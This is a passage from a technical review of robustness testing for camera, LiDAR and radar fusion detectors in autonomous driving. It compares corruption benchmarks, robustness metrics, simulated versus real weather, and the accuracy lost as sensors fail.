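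This kind of training does not help with some failures. MoME, whose selector was trained only on complete sensor losses, scored worse with very dark images than with no images. *ModalPatch* (2026) points out that UniBEV and CMT produce no meaningful detections when both sensors drop out at once. It proposes predicting the missing features from earlier frames.

Wu and colleagues tested transfer to real conditions. They trained a camera-LiDAR detector on 226 clear daytime scenes from Singapore and evaluated it on nuScenes recordings of rain, night and another city, Boston. Besides removing whole sensors, they tried masking parts of the view in a grid pattern. In the complementary version, the LiDAR keeps its points exactly where the image is blank, and the image is intact where the points are missing. The scores are mAP:

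| What training masked | Rain | Night | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the image | 42.8 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| One whole sensor | 42.9 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| The same parts of both sensors | 42.8 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| Complementary parts | 43.9 | 43.1 | 49.2 |
| Complementary parts, introduced gradually | 44.3 | 43.9 | 50.2 |

Removing whole sensors during training gained only 0.1 points over masking the image alone. Wu and colleagues argue that this method never gives the network examples of two working sensors of unequal quality, a condition that rain and darkness produce. Complementary masking provides such examples, and it helped in all three settings.

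Training on real examples of rain made a far larger difference than complementary masking. The complete CCF detector, which adds better depth estimates for the image queries, scored 44.7 in rain after training on the clear scenes and 72.9 after training on the full nuScenes training set, whose 700 scenes include rain. Part of that gain comes from having three times as many scenes and covering both cities, but complementary masking never added more than 2.6 points in the paper's comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues likewise call their network's robustness "distribution-dependent" and expect reliable results only where training has covered similar conditions. A team preparing a car for wet roads would probably gain more from recording wet roads than from refining how it removes sensors during training.

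## Testing across failure scenarios

Recordings of rain and fog are scarce, and recordings of broken sensors are scarcer, so researchers make most of their test data by damaging good data. They take labelled scenes that the detector did not train on, alter the images or point clouds by a known amount, and score the detector again. The labels stay the same because, as *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* notes, a sensor fault does not move the objects around the car. Because each damaged scene can be compared with its original, a change in the score comes from the damage rather than from differences in road or traffic.

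*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), an earlier benchmark for 2D detection in camera images, has 15 corruptions at five severities each. It forbids training on any of them because it is meant to measure how well a detector performs on unfamiliar corruptions. Chance also affects scores when, for example, software randomly selects which LiDAR points to delete. In their weather tests, Zhang and colleagues generated each type of corruption at each severity three times, ran Grace-BEV and the original detectors on the same three versions, and averaged the scores.

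### What the main benchmarks change

Most tests of camera-LiDAR detectors use altered copies of nuScenes. Yu and colleagues made nuScenes-R, which simulates sensor faults. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced nuScenes-C, which also covers weather, motion and distorted objects. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has fewer corruptions than nuScenes-C but defines the severity of many of them in physical units. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) added radar. K-Radar, from Paek and colleagues, contains data recorded in real bad weather rather than simulated weather.

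| Benchmark | What it contains | Severities | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-R | 7 faults: narrowed LiDAR view, objects without LiDAR points, missing cameras, muddy lenses, misaligned cameras, frozen LiDAR, frozen cameras | Different for each fault | Weather, radar, simultaneous faults |
| nuScenes-C | 27 corruptions: 4 of weather, 10 of sensors, 3 of motion, 8 of objects, 2 of alignment | 5 each | Radar, muddy lenses, total loss of a sensor |
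| MultiCorrupt | 10 corruptions, including fog, snow, darkness, missing camera frames and fewer LiDAR beams | 3 each | Radar, muddy lenses, total loss of LiDAR |
| Occluded nuScenes | Dirt, water, haze and scratches on lenses; lost, thinned or noisy radar; missing LiDAR regions or points | Mostly adjustable, such as 0 to 99% of points lost | Frozen or misaligned data |
| K-Radar | Real fog, rain, sleet, light snow and heavy snow | Broad categories | Broken sensors, the same scenes in clear weather |

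Severity levels are not standardized across benchmarks. MultiCorrupt's three fog levels correspond to a visibility of 300, 150 and 50 metres, and its three snow levels to snowfall of 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. The heaviest snow in nuScenes-C, about 7 millimetres per hour, is close to MultiCorrupt's lightest.

Tests with the same label can simulate different conditions. Averaged over five severities of snow, BEVFusion scores 62.8 mAP in Dong and colleagues' test, while two versions of it each score about 29 in Zhang and colleagues' own simulation, also averaged over five severities. The LiDAR-only CenterPoint scores 55.9 in the first test and 27.9 in the second, but the camera-only DETR3D scores about 5 in both. The two simulations therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they damage the LiDAR data.

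Occluded nuScenes fills a gap with its radar tests, but some of its simulations are crude. Kumar and colleagues imitate heavy rain and fog by deleting LiDAR points at random, with the same probability at every distance. Real fog does not thin the points evenly, so although the test is a good measure of how a detector handles thinner data, it is a poor guide to performance in fog.

The older benchmarks remain in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) reports results on nuScenes-C and KITTI-C. KITTI-C applies 24 of the nuScenes-C corruptions to KITTI, an older dataset of clear-weather driving.

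### The relative performance ratio

Many papers condense a table of failures into one number, the relative performance ratio R (average score under failure divided by clean score). Park and colleagues tested MoME on six failures:

- 55.0 mAP with four LiDAR beams
- 42.5 with no LiDAR
- 50.6 with a LiDAR view of 120 degrees
- 67.0 when half of the objects lose their LiDAR points
- 63.6 with no cameras
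- 65.6 with muddy lenses

The six scores average 57.4, and the clean score is 71.2, so:

R = 57.4 / 71.2 ≈ 80.6%

The published figure is 80.5%, probably because of rounding.

A detector can raise R by doing worse on clean data. The version of MoME that always used the most confident decoder had an R of 113%, but it averaged only about 37.7 under failure, almost 20 points below MoME, and scored 33.4 on clean data. A buyer who compared only R would choose this version over MoME, even though it performs worse both on clean data and under failure.

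The same effect can go unnoticed when it is smaller. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a camera-LiDAR detector, MVX-Net, on the kinds of fault they later tested. R rose from 63% to 69%, as the average score under faults rose from 38.4 to 40.9 and the clean score fell from 61.0 to 59.4. With the old clean score as the divisor, R would have reached only 67%, so almost a third of its rise came from the lower clean score. The average under LiDAR faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6, but larger gains under camera faults raised the overall average.

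R also depends on which failures are averaged. For TransFusion, Yu and colleagues report an R of 79% and Park and colleagues report 54%, both with a clean score of 66.9. Park's team included a test with no LiDAR data, in which TransFusion scores zero. Yu's team left that test out of the average and included frozen and misaligned cameras, which hardly affect this detector. BEVFusion has an R of 62% in Park's table but 89% on nuScenes-C, where 18 of the 27 corruptions lower its score by less than 5 points each. These figures are correct for the failures tested but don't measure BEVFusion's robustness in general.

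A paper that reports R should therefore also report the clean score, the score under each failure, the lowest of those scores, and the score of a good single-sensor detector under the same failure.

Beemelmanns and colleagues divide a detector's score under each corruption by a reference detector's score under the same corruption, and subtract 1. This ratio avoids the problem with the divisor because it does not use clean accuracy. Applying it to the averages above, with CMT as the reference at 55.1, puts MoME 4% ahead of CMT and the confidence-based version 32% behind.

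### Simulated and real weather

If simulated weather were realistic, a detector should lose about as much accuracy in it as in real weather. PointPillars, a LiDAR-only detector, allows a rough check because Dong and colleagues tested it in simulated weather on two datasets, and Paek and colleagues tested it in real weather. The table shows the change from its score in clear conditions, or for nuScenes-C from its score on unaltered data:

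| Weather | nuScenes-C, simulated | KITTI-C, simulated | K-Radar, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | −12% | −18% | −19% |
| Rain | 0% | −54% | −15% |
| Snow | 0% | −53% | −22% light, −43% heavy |
| Sleet | not tested | not tested | −57% |

The results for fog are fairly close. For rain and snow, the two simulations differ from each other more than either differs from reality. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes perform better in bad weather because that dataset contains rain. The three datasets also use different LiDARs and scoring rules, and PointPillars trained on bad weather only in K-Radar and, to a lesser extent, nuScenes. The table is too rough to show which simulation is more accurate, but it shows that a percentage measured in one snow simulation poorly predicts the result in another.

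Sleet caused the largest loss, and none of the simulated benchmarks includes it. Paek and colleagues explain that sleet froze on the front of the LiDAR and blocked the laser, while raindrops slid off. Heavy snow also piled up on the sensor. A simulation that only adds snowflakes to the air does not reproduce this buildup.

Real rain in nuScenes is a closer comparison because the detectors, sensors and scoring rules are the same. Dong and colleagues found that most detectors, except camera-only ones, performed similarly in simulated and real rain. BEVFusion scored 66.1 in simulated rain and 68.7 in real rain, and CenterPoint scored 56.1 and 54.2. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 20.4 in simulated rain but 36.3 in real rain, slightly above its 34.3 in sunshine. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of generating realistic rainy images.

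CenterPoint leads BEVFormer, the best camera-only detector in the comparison, by 31 points in simulated rain but only 10 points in real rain. An engineer who relied on the simulation to choose a fallback model would underestimate how useful the cameras are when the LiDAR fails in rain.

Tests on recorded weather have their own weakness, because the scenes change along with the weather. K-Radar's fog data lasts about six minutes and comes from six sequences, all recorded by day on mountain roads or at the roadside. A radar-only detector scored 76.2 in fog and 58.5 in normal weather, measured on box outlines seen from above. Fog does not improve radar, so the foggy scenes were probably easier. In nuScenes, the night scenes appear to be harder. Park and colleagues list a score of 35.4 at night for CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, compared with 56.2 overall. CenterPoint keeps its full score in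 the simulated night used by Zhang and colleagues, which leaves the LiDAR data unchanged. Real darkness hardly affects LiDAR either, so the real night scenes must differ from the day scenes in more than light.

K-Radar's labels may also favour radar slightly. Where bad weather had erased an object from the LiDAR data, the annotators drew its box using the radar data and a dashboard camera. An object that neither showed would have no label, so missing it would not lower a detector's score. Simulated tests are therefore better for isolating a fault's effect, while recorded tests are better for finding effects nobody thought to simulate.

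### 64 conditions and 4,032 transitions

Real cars can have several impaired sensors at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a camera, a LiDAR and a radar can each be healthy, mildly degraded, severely degraded or lost, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conditions. Only 10 of them have at most one impaired sensor, so a benchmark that tests one fault at a time covers less than a sixth of the total.

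A system that switches models also has to keep working when one condition changes to another. Each of the 64 conditions can change to any of the other 63, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 transitions. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes of driving. Running it once in every condition means processing 53 hours of driving data, and running it once for every transition means processing 3,360 hours, or 140 days. Testing different kinds of fog or different start times for the fault would add to this total.

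Testers have to choose a sample, and there are several ways to do so:

- **Cover every pair.** Sixteen conditions are enough to include every combination of states for any two sensors. Number the states from 0 to 3, combine each camera state with each LiDAR state, and give the radar the sum of the two numbers, subtracting 4 if the sum is 4 or more. This can miss a problem that needs one particular combination of all three.
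- **Change one sensor at a time.** Each condition then has 9 possible successors, which reduces 4,032 transitions to 576. One long test can chain them together, because each transition ends where another begins. At 20 seconds each, they take 3.2 hours.
- **Sample at random.** If a problem affects 1% of test cases, 300 random cases have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A problem that affects 0.1% needs about 3,000.
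- **Weight by frequency.** Drawing common conditions more often gives a better estimate of average performance on the road, but leaves few tests of rare and dangerous ones.
- **Search for trouble.** *FaultGene* (2026) describes a language model that generates combinations of driving scenario and fault. The evaluation used 600 combinations to refine the method and 200 others to test it. A search like this can find failures with fewer runs, but the share of its tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in normal driving.

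These methods work best together. A sensible plan would test all 64 conditions on a few scenes, run the 576 single-sensor transitions, and test a list of known shared causes of failure, such as fog that degrades the camera and LiDAR together. Random tests could then reveal problems not on the list.

### Switches, intermittent faults and shared causes

Most benchmarks keep a sensor in one condition for the whole test. No healthy sensor fails partway through, so the score does not include the delay before the alarm, a wrong choice by the selector, or the tracks lost during the switch. In the tunnel test by Mukherjee and colleagues, however, the LiDAR failed during the run.

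Averaging results over a whole scene would hide much of what goes wrong when a system switches to its fallback. If a car detects nothing for half a second in a 20-second scene, it loses only about 2.5% of its detections, but at motorway speed it travels 15 metres in that time. A test of switching should start with all sensors working, introduce the fault partway through and remove it before the end. The results should include how long the system takes to switch to its fallback and back, the objects missed during each switch, the tracks lost and the number of needless switches.

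Faults that come and go have received a little more attention. Yu and colleagues froze between 10% and 90% of frames, either scattered through the data or in consecutive blocks. In both cases, scores fell linearly as the share of frozen frames rose, so the benchmark keeps only the 50% setting. This is a reasonable shortcut for detection scores, but the two patterns are very different for a car. In a 20-second scene with half the frames frozen, scattered freezes might each last half a second or a second, which a tracker can bridge, while a single block would last 10 seconds.

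In MultiCorrupt, each camera independently loses 20, 40 or 60% of its frames, depending on the severity. At 60%, all six cameras are missing in 4.7% of frames and all six are present in only 0.4%. The set of working cameras therefore changes constantly, which would make this a demanding test for a selector with a dwell time. But independent losses don't closely simulate a failed power supply or network cable, which could remove all six cameras at once and keep them off.

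Failures with a shared cause matter because fusion relies on one sensor to compensate for another. Dong and colleagues tested a fusion detector called Focals Conv on KITTI, adding noise to the camera and LiDAR data at the same time. Its accuracy fell below that of LiDAR-only detectors, which camera noise cannot affect. The drop was much smaller when only one sensor's data was noisy.

When one cause, such as fog, affects several sensors, a realistic test also has to simulate it consistently across them. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the settings of their LiDAR fog simulation to generate the fog in the camera images, so both sensors show the same visibility. If a test instead combines thick fog in the camera images with clear air in the LiDAR data, a selector can pass by relying on the LiDAR, but that choice would fail on a real foggy road.

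### Testing the driving

Detection scores don't measure whether the car would have crashed. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding road scenes in bad weather, notes that most research treats such weather as a sensing problem and that its effect on decisions is largely unexplored. To measure that effect, researchers need a closed-loop test, where each mistake changes what happens next.

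*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* describes a test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car drives every route three times, once with a corrupted camera, once with a corrupted LiDAR and once with both corrupted. Some runs use more severe faults than the training did. But each fault lasts for the entire route, so the test doesn't show how the car reacts when a sensor fails partway through. The camera and LiDAR faults are also chosen independently, so the test leaves out most cases where a single cause affects both sensors.

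*FaultGene* comes closer to a real vehicle by using a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the driving software runs on an embedded computer while CARLA simulates the road. It tests two systems. The first has separate modules for perception, planning and control, and the test shows how a fault spreads from one module to the next. The second, PilotNet, steers directly from front-camera images. The tests include several rates of lost camera frames. PilotNet has no second sensor to fall back on, so its results show how sensitive it is to a fault but not how well a fallback works.

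Both designs could more directly compare a car with a failed sensor to one with working sensors. *Fail2Drive* (2026), which tests driving systems in unfamiliar situations, pairs every altered route with an unaltered one at the same place and with equivalent traffic. The same method would suit sensor faults, with the car driving a route once with all sensors working and once with the LiDAR failing at a chosen junction.

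Driving tests also need better scores. The standard measure in CARLA is:

driving score = share of the route completed × infraction score

The infraction score starts at 1, and each collision or traffic offence multiplies it by a number below 1. The driving score is this number times the fraction of the route completed. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that the driving score can fall when a car drives further at the same rate of infractions. Suppose a car commits one infraction with a multiplier of 0.7 in each quarter of a route. It scores 0.75 × 0.7³ = 0.257 if it stops after three quarters, and 0.7⁴ = 0.240 if it finishes.

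For graceful degradation, the opposite error, scoring unsafe driving above a safe stop, is more serious. A car that loses too many sensors to continue and parks safely after a tenth of the route scores at most 0.1, while one that continues with almost no sensor input and finishes after three such infractions scores 0.34. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a related weakness in robot navigation, where measures based on reaching the goal score a correct stop in front of an impassable gap the same as a failure. Tests of fallback systems should therefore count collisions, completed routes and justified stops separately.

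According to *Beyond Infraction Scores*, simulators that generate realistic sensor data with neural networks still require too much computation for large numbers of repeated runs. A method that needs less computation skips the sensor data and gives the planner the true positions of objects with artificial errors added. Engineers could measure the typical errors of the full model and the fallback, then switch from one error pattern to the other mid-drive. This would test how the planner and tracker handle a switch, but not whether the system detects the fault, because the monitor needs the raw data that this method leaves out.

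## How much accuracy is lost as more sensors fail

A camera-LiDAR detector that loses its LiDAR can lose nearly four times as much accuracy as one that loses all its cameras. Park and colleagues measured this on nuScenes with simulated failures. They tested MoME and CMT, the detector it builds on:

| Failure | MoME mAP | MoME NDS | CMT mAP | CMT NDS | MoME's loss in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
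| None | 71.2 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 72.9 | – |
| Half of the objects lose their LiDAR points | 67.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 70.4 | 4.2 |
| Mud on the lenses | 65.6 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| No cameras | 63.6 | 69.5 | 61.7 | 68.1 | 7.6 |
| 4 LiDAR beams | 55.0 | 63.0 | 54.9 | 62.2 | 16.2 |
| LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees ahead | 50.6 | 58.3 | 43.9 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| No LiDAR | 42.5 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 44.7 | 28.7 |

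Cutting the nuScenes car's LiDAR from 32 beams to four removes seven eighths of the beams, and MoME loses 56% as much accuracy as it does with no LiDAR. Narrowing the LiDAR's view to 120 degrees removes only two thirds of the surroundings, but MoME loses 72% as much as with no LiDAR. MoME therefore loses less accuracy when LiDAR data is sparse all around the car than when it is missing from some directions.

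MoME's lead over CMT is largest with the narrowed view (6.7 points) and with no LiDAR (4.2). With four beams, the lead is 0.1 points. Choosing a decoder seems to help most when one sensor clearly provides no useful data.

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller gaps by removing LiDAR returns from more and more regions around labelled objects. At three increasing levels of removal, BEVFusion lost 4.1, 9.3 and 16.0 mAP from its clean score. With the Grace-BEV changes, it lost 1.6, 4.4 and 8.5.

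### Why losing the LiDAR costs more

A detector can lose accuracy by missing objects or by drawing worse boxes around the ones it finds. Subtracting the mAP part of the NDS formula separates the two, leaving the five average errors on matched boxes. For MoME, the mean of those errors is 0.24 with both sensors, 0.25 without cameras and 0.46 without LiDAR. MoME therefore finds fewer objects without cameras but describes them about as well as before, while losing LiDAR makes it worse at both.

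Position errors also lower mAP directly. If a camera-based detector places a car 1.5 metres from its true position, the detection counts as correct at the 2-metre and 4-metre thresholds but as a false alarm at 0.5 and 1 metre.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for another camera-LiDAR detector, which kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. The paper attributes this to LiDAR supplying the geometry needed to place objects precisely, while cameras mainly help to recognise objects and place them roughly.

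Cameras add little accuracy to a detector that already has LiDAR. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues on the nuScenes validation set, the best camera-only detector scored 37.0 mAP, the best LiDAR-only detector 65.1, and the best fusion detector 71.1. Cameras therefore add about 6 points to a good LiDAR detector, and accuracy drops by a similar amount when they fail.

Some objects have larger losses than that small average. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the objects that only the camera detector found, including traffic cones, were most common 10 to 30 metres from the car. A car that loses its cameras may therefore detect most vehicles but miss cones at a distance where it needs to steer around them. Detection depended more on LiDAR for objects behind the car than for those in front.

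In a car without LiDAR, radar can take over LiDAR's dominant role. *SFGFusion* (2025) combines a camera with 4D radar. On the View-of-Delft dataset, it scored 55.8 mAP with both sensors, 48.4 with radar alone and 8.2 with the camera alone. The camera score is low partly because the camera branch was built to supply features for fusion and was not adapted to detect objects on its own.

In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a race car that used only camera and radar for tracking also made clearly larger position errors, both along and across its direction of travel. The paper attributes an increase in distance error to a longer tracking range, because only the less precise camera and radar detections are available beyond the LiDAR's reach. Average errors can therefore rise because a system finds harder objects. The errors in NDS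 leave out every object the detector missed, so MoME's boxes may look almost unaffected by camera loss partly because some of the hardest objects are missing from the average.

### The surviving sensor sets a practical ceiling

A fallback has only the remaining sensors' data, so a good detector built for those sensors shows roughly how well the fallback can do. Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV scores 32.8 mAP, compared with 32.6 for the camera-only detector that Zhang and colleagues trained as its starting point. Grace-BEV leads by slightly more on NDS, at 39.9 to 38.2. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the same design to two other fusion detectors, which scored 34.2 and 34.7 without LiDAR.

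Grace-BEV loses 35.5 points when the LiDAR fails. Its fallback already matches the camera-only detector, so a better selector could hardly reduce that loss.

A better camera model could raise the limit on accuracy without LiDAR. MoME scores 42.5 without LiDAR, compared with 37.0 for the best camera-only detector in Zhao's comparison and 40.6 for a version of CMT built only for cameras. The limit therefore depends on the image encoder and how it was trained, and it rises as camera-only detection improves. If a team's detector already reaches its camera-only score when LiDAR fails, improving the camera path will probably help more than further work on switching.

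Design can also limit the harm that a corrupted sensor does to a healthy one. *Perception Beyond the Visible* describes a fusion method for 3D panoptic segmentation that gives unreliable image features less weight. Under sensor failures, the method lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a strong existing method. It could avoid the larger loss because the healthy sensor's data still contained the information.

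Memory offers a way above the ceiling for a short time, because earlier frames from the failed sensor still describe the scene. *ModalPatch* stores features from the last six frames, predicts the missing ones from them, and gives uncertain predictions less weight when it combines the sensors. The paper tested it on nuScenes by dropping the camera data and the LiDAR data independently of each other, so that both were sometimes missing. The scores are mAP:

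| Frames lost by each sensor | Both missing | UniBEV | UniBEV with memory | CMT | CMT with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 64.2 | 64.2 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 59.7 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| 30% | 9% | 48.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 25% | 35.5 | 46.3 | 27.2 | 44.2 |

In a separate test, UniBEV had only its LiDAR, and half of the LiDAR frames were missing. Memory raised its score from 23.9 to 36.6. With no missing frames it scored 58.2, so if it had detected objects as well as that in half the frames and found none in the rest, it would have averaged only about 29. Memory must therefore have helped UniBEV detect objects in frames with no sensor data.

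These outages are short, lasting two frames on average when each frame has a 50% chance of going missing. During a longer outage, the method would have to predict new features from its own earlier predictions, and errors could build up. The results support using memory during brief outages, but they don't show that it can replace a LiDAR that has stopped working.

### When two of three sensors fail

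Tests with only a camera and a LiDAR can't show what happens after a second total failure, because no sensor is left. Paek and Kong tested ASF, their network for a camera, a LiDAR and a 4D radar, with all seven combinations of those sensors. The scores below all come from the same trained network. They are AP for full 3D boxes at an IoU of 0.3, measured in the real weather recorded in K-Radar. C, L and R stand for camera, LiDAR and radar.

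For saloon cars:

| Weather | C+L+R | L+R | C+L | C+R | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.3 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 52.7 | 73.0 | 47.3 | 14.8 |
| Normal | 78.8 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 49.1 | 73.0 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Overcast | 87.6 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 62.4 | 86.1 | 58.8 | 7.7 |
| Fog | 93.7 | 95.5 | 93.4 | 84.6 | 92.9 | 84.4 | – |
| Rain | 72.9 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 44.6 | 64.3 | 41.0 | – |
| Sleet | 74.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 64.9 | 45.9 | – |
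| Light snow | 91.2 | 91.0 | 87.3 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 66.1 | – |
| Heavy snow | 65.8 | 65.4 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 56.5 | – |

For buses and trucks, which have no scores in fog:

| Weather | C+L+R | L+R | C+L | C+R | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.4 | 59.9 | 53.0 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 34.2 | 9.6 |
| Normal | 52.7 | 52.5 | 49.1 | 24.4 | 53.7 | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Overcast | 77.4 | 71.6 | 60.1 | 41.4 | 74.8 | 40.9 | 17.2 |
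| Rain | 8.0 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 | – |
| Sleet | 69.2 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 23.4 | 69.1 | 21.1 | – |
| Light snow | 87.9 | 88.1 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 83.5 | – |
| Heavy snow | 68.9 | 68.9 | 39.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 51.2 | – |

The number of failed sensors is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. For saloon cars over all weather, ASF scores 73.0 when both the camera and radar fail, but only 52.7 when just the LiDAR fails. Compared with using all three sensors, the score drops by 2.0 points without the camera, 2.9 without the radar and 26.6 without the LiDAR.

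Accuracy falls most when the LiDAR fails after the radar, leaving only the camera. In normal weather, this lowers the saloon-car score from 78.3 to 14.9. If the radar is still working, losing the LiDAR leaves the score at 49.1. The radar therefore adds 34 points when the LiDAR has failed. It adds only half a point when all the sensors work, so a designer who judged it by that alone might leave it out.

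LiDAR is the most important sensor in every type of weather except heavy snow. In heavy snow, accuracy for saloon cars drops by 8.7 points without the radar and 8.6 without the LiDAR, effectively a tie. The radar is clearly more important for buses and trucks in heavy snow, where accuracy drops by 29.3 points without the radar and 12.4 without the LiDAR. For saloon cars, sleet falls between heavy snow and the other types of weather, with a drop of 10.0 points without the radar and 28.2 without the LiDAR. Removing the camera never makes a large difference for saloon cars.

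Losing a second sensor reduces accuracy more under a stricter test. At an IoU of 0.5, the score for saloon cars across all weather is 52.9 with three sensors, 52.1 with LiDAR and radar, and 41.1 with LiDAR alone. Losing the radar after the camera lowers the score by 11.0 points, compared with 4.3 at an IoU of 0.3. LiDAR alone still finds most of the cars, but adding radar helps place and size the boxes more accurately.

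The camera results apply more to ASF than to cameras in general. Paek and Kong used a single front camera, and trained its encoder only on scenes in normal or overcast weather because they judged camera images to be of little use in bad weather. The score fell to 14.9, but it would probably fall much less with a stronger camera network.

The truck results are also less reliable than those for saloon cars. K-Radar contains 7,449 labelled buses and trucks, compared with 37,213 saloon cars. In overcast weather, ASF scores 74.8 for trucks with LiDAR alone and 60.1 when it also has the camera. Adding the camera may worsen detection there, but a small number of distinct trucks could also produce the gap. In rain, every combination scores below 9, so the rain scores are weak evidence about any sensor.

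Paek and Kong also compared damaged sensors with missing ones. With a damaged camera, ASF scored 77.6 for saloon cars, about the same as its 77.3 with no camera. With a LiDAR that had lost its forward returns, it scored 58.9, against 52.7 with no LiDAR. ASF did no worse with damaged data than with none, which suggests that its attention layer largely ignored the damaged data. But a few of the published scores conflict. For the damaged LiDAR in sleet, the main table gives 52.3 and the appendix 65.4.

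### When weather degrades several sensors at once

Bad weather can lower the best accuracy a fallback can reach, because it degrades data from the sensors the fallback would use. In the simulated weather that Zhang and colleagues applied to nuScenes, fog, snow, rain and sunlight affect both the images and the LiDAR points, while night affects only the images. The table gives mAP for Grace-BEV, with its BEVFusion baseline in brackets. On clean data, Grace-BEV scores 68.3 and BEVFusion scores 66.9.

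| Weather | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 64.7 (63.7) | 64.4 (63.2) | 64.0 (62.7) | 63.7 (62.3) | 63.6 (62.1) |
| Sunlight | 67.1 (65.2) | 65.2 (63.5) | 63.8 (61.4) | 61.5 (58.9) | 59.4 (56.3) |
| Fog | 67.9 (65.6) | 66.5 (64.3) | 65.2 (62.0) | 62.1 (57.9) | 55.4 (50.0) |
| Rain | 67.2 (65.5) | 65.6 (62.9) | 61.6 (57.4) | 54.1 (48.5) | 44.0 (37.4) |
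| Snow | 61.0 (59.4) | 51.6 (48.8) | 31.8 (28.1) | 12.1 (7.0) | 2.5 (0.5) |

Two partly degraded sensors can be better than one perfect sensor. Grace-BEV scores 55.4 in the heaviest fog, but only 32.8 with clean images and no LiDAR. It scores 63.6 on the darkest night, the same as when it loses all six cameras.

In snow, by contrast, Grace-BEV loses about 20 points from level 2 to level 3 and another 20 from level 3 to level 4. Its level 4 score of 12.1 is again close to that of the better single-sensor model, with the LiDAR-only CenterPoint at 11.9 and the camera-only DETR3D at 0.0. At level 5, CenterPoint scores 1.3.

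Grace-BEV's advantage over its baseline in rain grows steadily from 1.7 points at level 1 to 6.6 at level 5. In snow it grows from 1.6 points at level 1 to 5.1 at level 4, then shrinks to 2.0 at level 5, where Grace-BEV scores 2.5 and the baseline 0.5, both too low to be useful in a car. Fallback design helps most when the weather is bad enough to disrupt ordinary fusion but the sensors still capture usable information.

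Adding a sensor that weather affects less, such as radar, can recover some of the lost accuracy. In real heavy snow on K-Radar, ASF scores 65.8 for saloon cars with all three sensors, 13.0 points less than in normal weather. Without radar, the loss is 21.2 points. These losses can't be compared directly with Grace-BEV's, because K-Radar's snowy and normal-weather scenes differ in more than weather, and its heavy snow may be milder than the simulation's highest levels.

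### The same detector scores differently in different papers

Park and colleagues report that MoME scores 42.5 mAP without LiDAR and 63.6 without cameras, while Zhang and colleagues report 40.6 and 61.4. MoME's lead over CMT without LiDAR is 4.2 points in the first paper and 2.8 in the second. A two-point gap between detectors from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Some disagreements between papers' reported scores are large enough to change a paper's main result. Zhao and colleagues report that their SARFusion detector scores 69.2 in simulated fog, 7.8 points above the best competing method, CMT, at 61.4. Park and colleagues list CMT at 66.3 in fog, which would cut the lead to 2.9 points. They also list MoME at 67.9, only 1.3 points below SARFusion, but Zhao's weather comparison leaves MoME out. Both papers list scores of 66.3 and 62.6 for CMT, but under different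 types of weather, so one of the tables may have its columns mixed up.

Published results differ most for CMT with cameras alone. *ModalPatch* reports 0.26 mAP, while Park and colleagues report 38.3. *ModalPatch* used the officially released weights and filled the missing LiDAR features with zeros. CMT scores 0.0 with cameras alone if no sensor is ever removed during training, so the released weights may come from a version that was never trained without LiDAR. Engineers who choose a model for its published robustness should repeat the sensor-loss test on the weights they download.

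### Why a long-run average hides the loss

Suppose that a car's LiDAR is missing 0.1% of the time and everything else works. MoME's average score is then:

0.999 × 71.2 + 0.001 × 42.5 ≈ 71.17

If the LiDAR is missing 0.1% of the time, MoME's average accuracy falls by 0.03 points, although it loses 28.7 points whenever the LiDAR is gone. The LiDAR would have to be missing about 3.5% of the time to lower the average by one point. But 0.1% of ten hours' driving is 36 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed covers about a kilometre.

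The calculation slightly overestimates accuracy, because mAP ranks the boxes from all frames together rather than averaging over frames. *ModalPatch* tests UniBEV with each sensor losing half of its frames, so each of four states occurs a quarter of the time: both sensors (score 64.2), LiDAR only (58.2), cameras only (35.0) and neither (0). These scores average 39.4, but the measured score is 35.5. For an outage of 0.1%, any such correction would be far too small to make the loss visible.

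The average can even favour the more dangerous system. Under the same conditions, a detector that scored 71.3 with all sensors and 0.0 without LiDAR would average 71.23, higher than MoME's 71.17, even though it would detect nothing for those 36 seconds.

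## Computing time, memory and engineering effort

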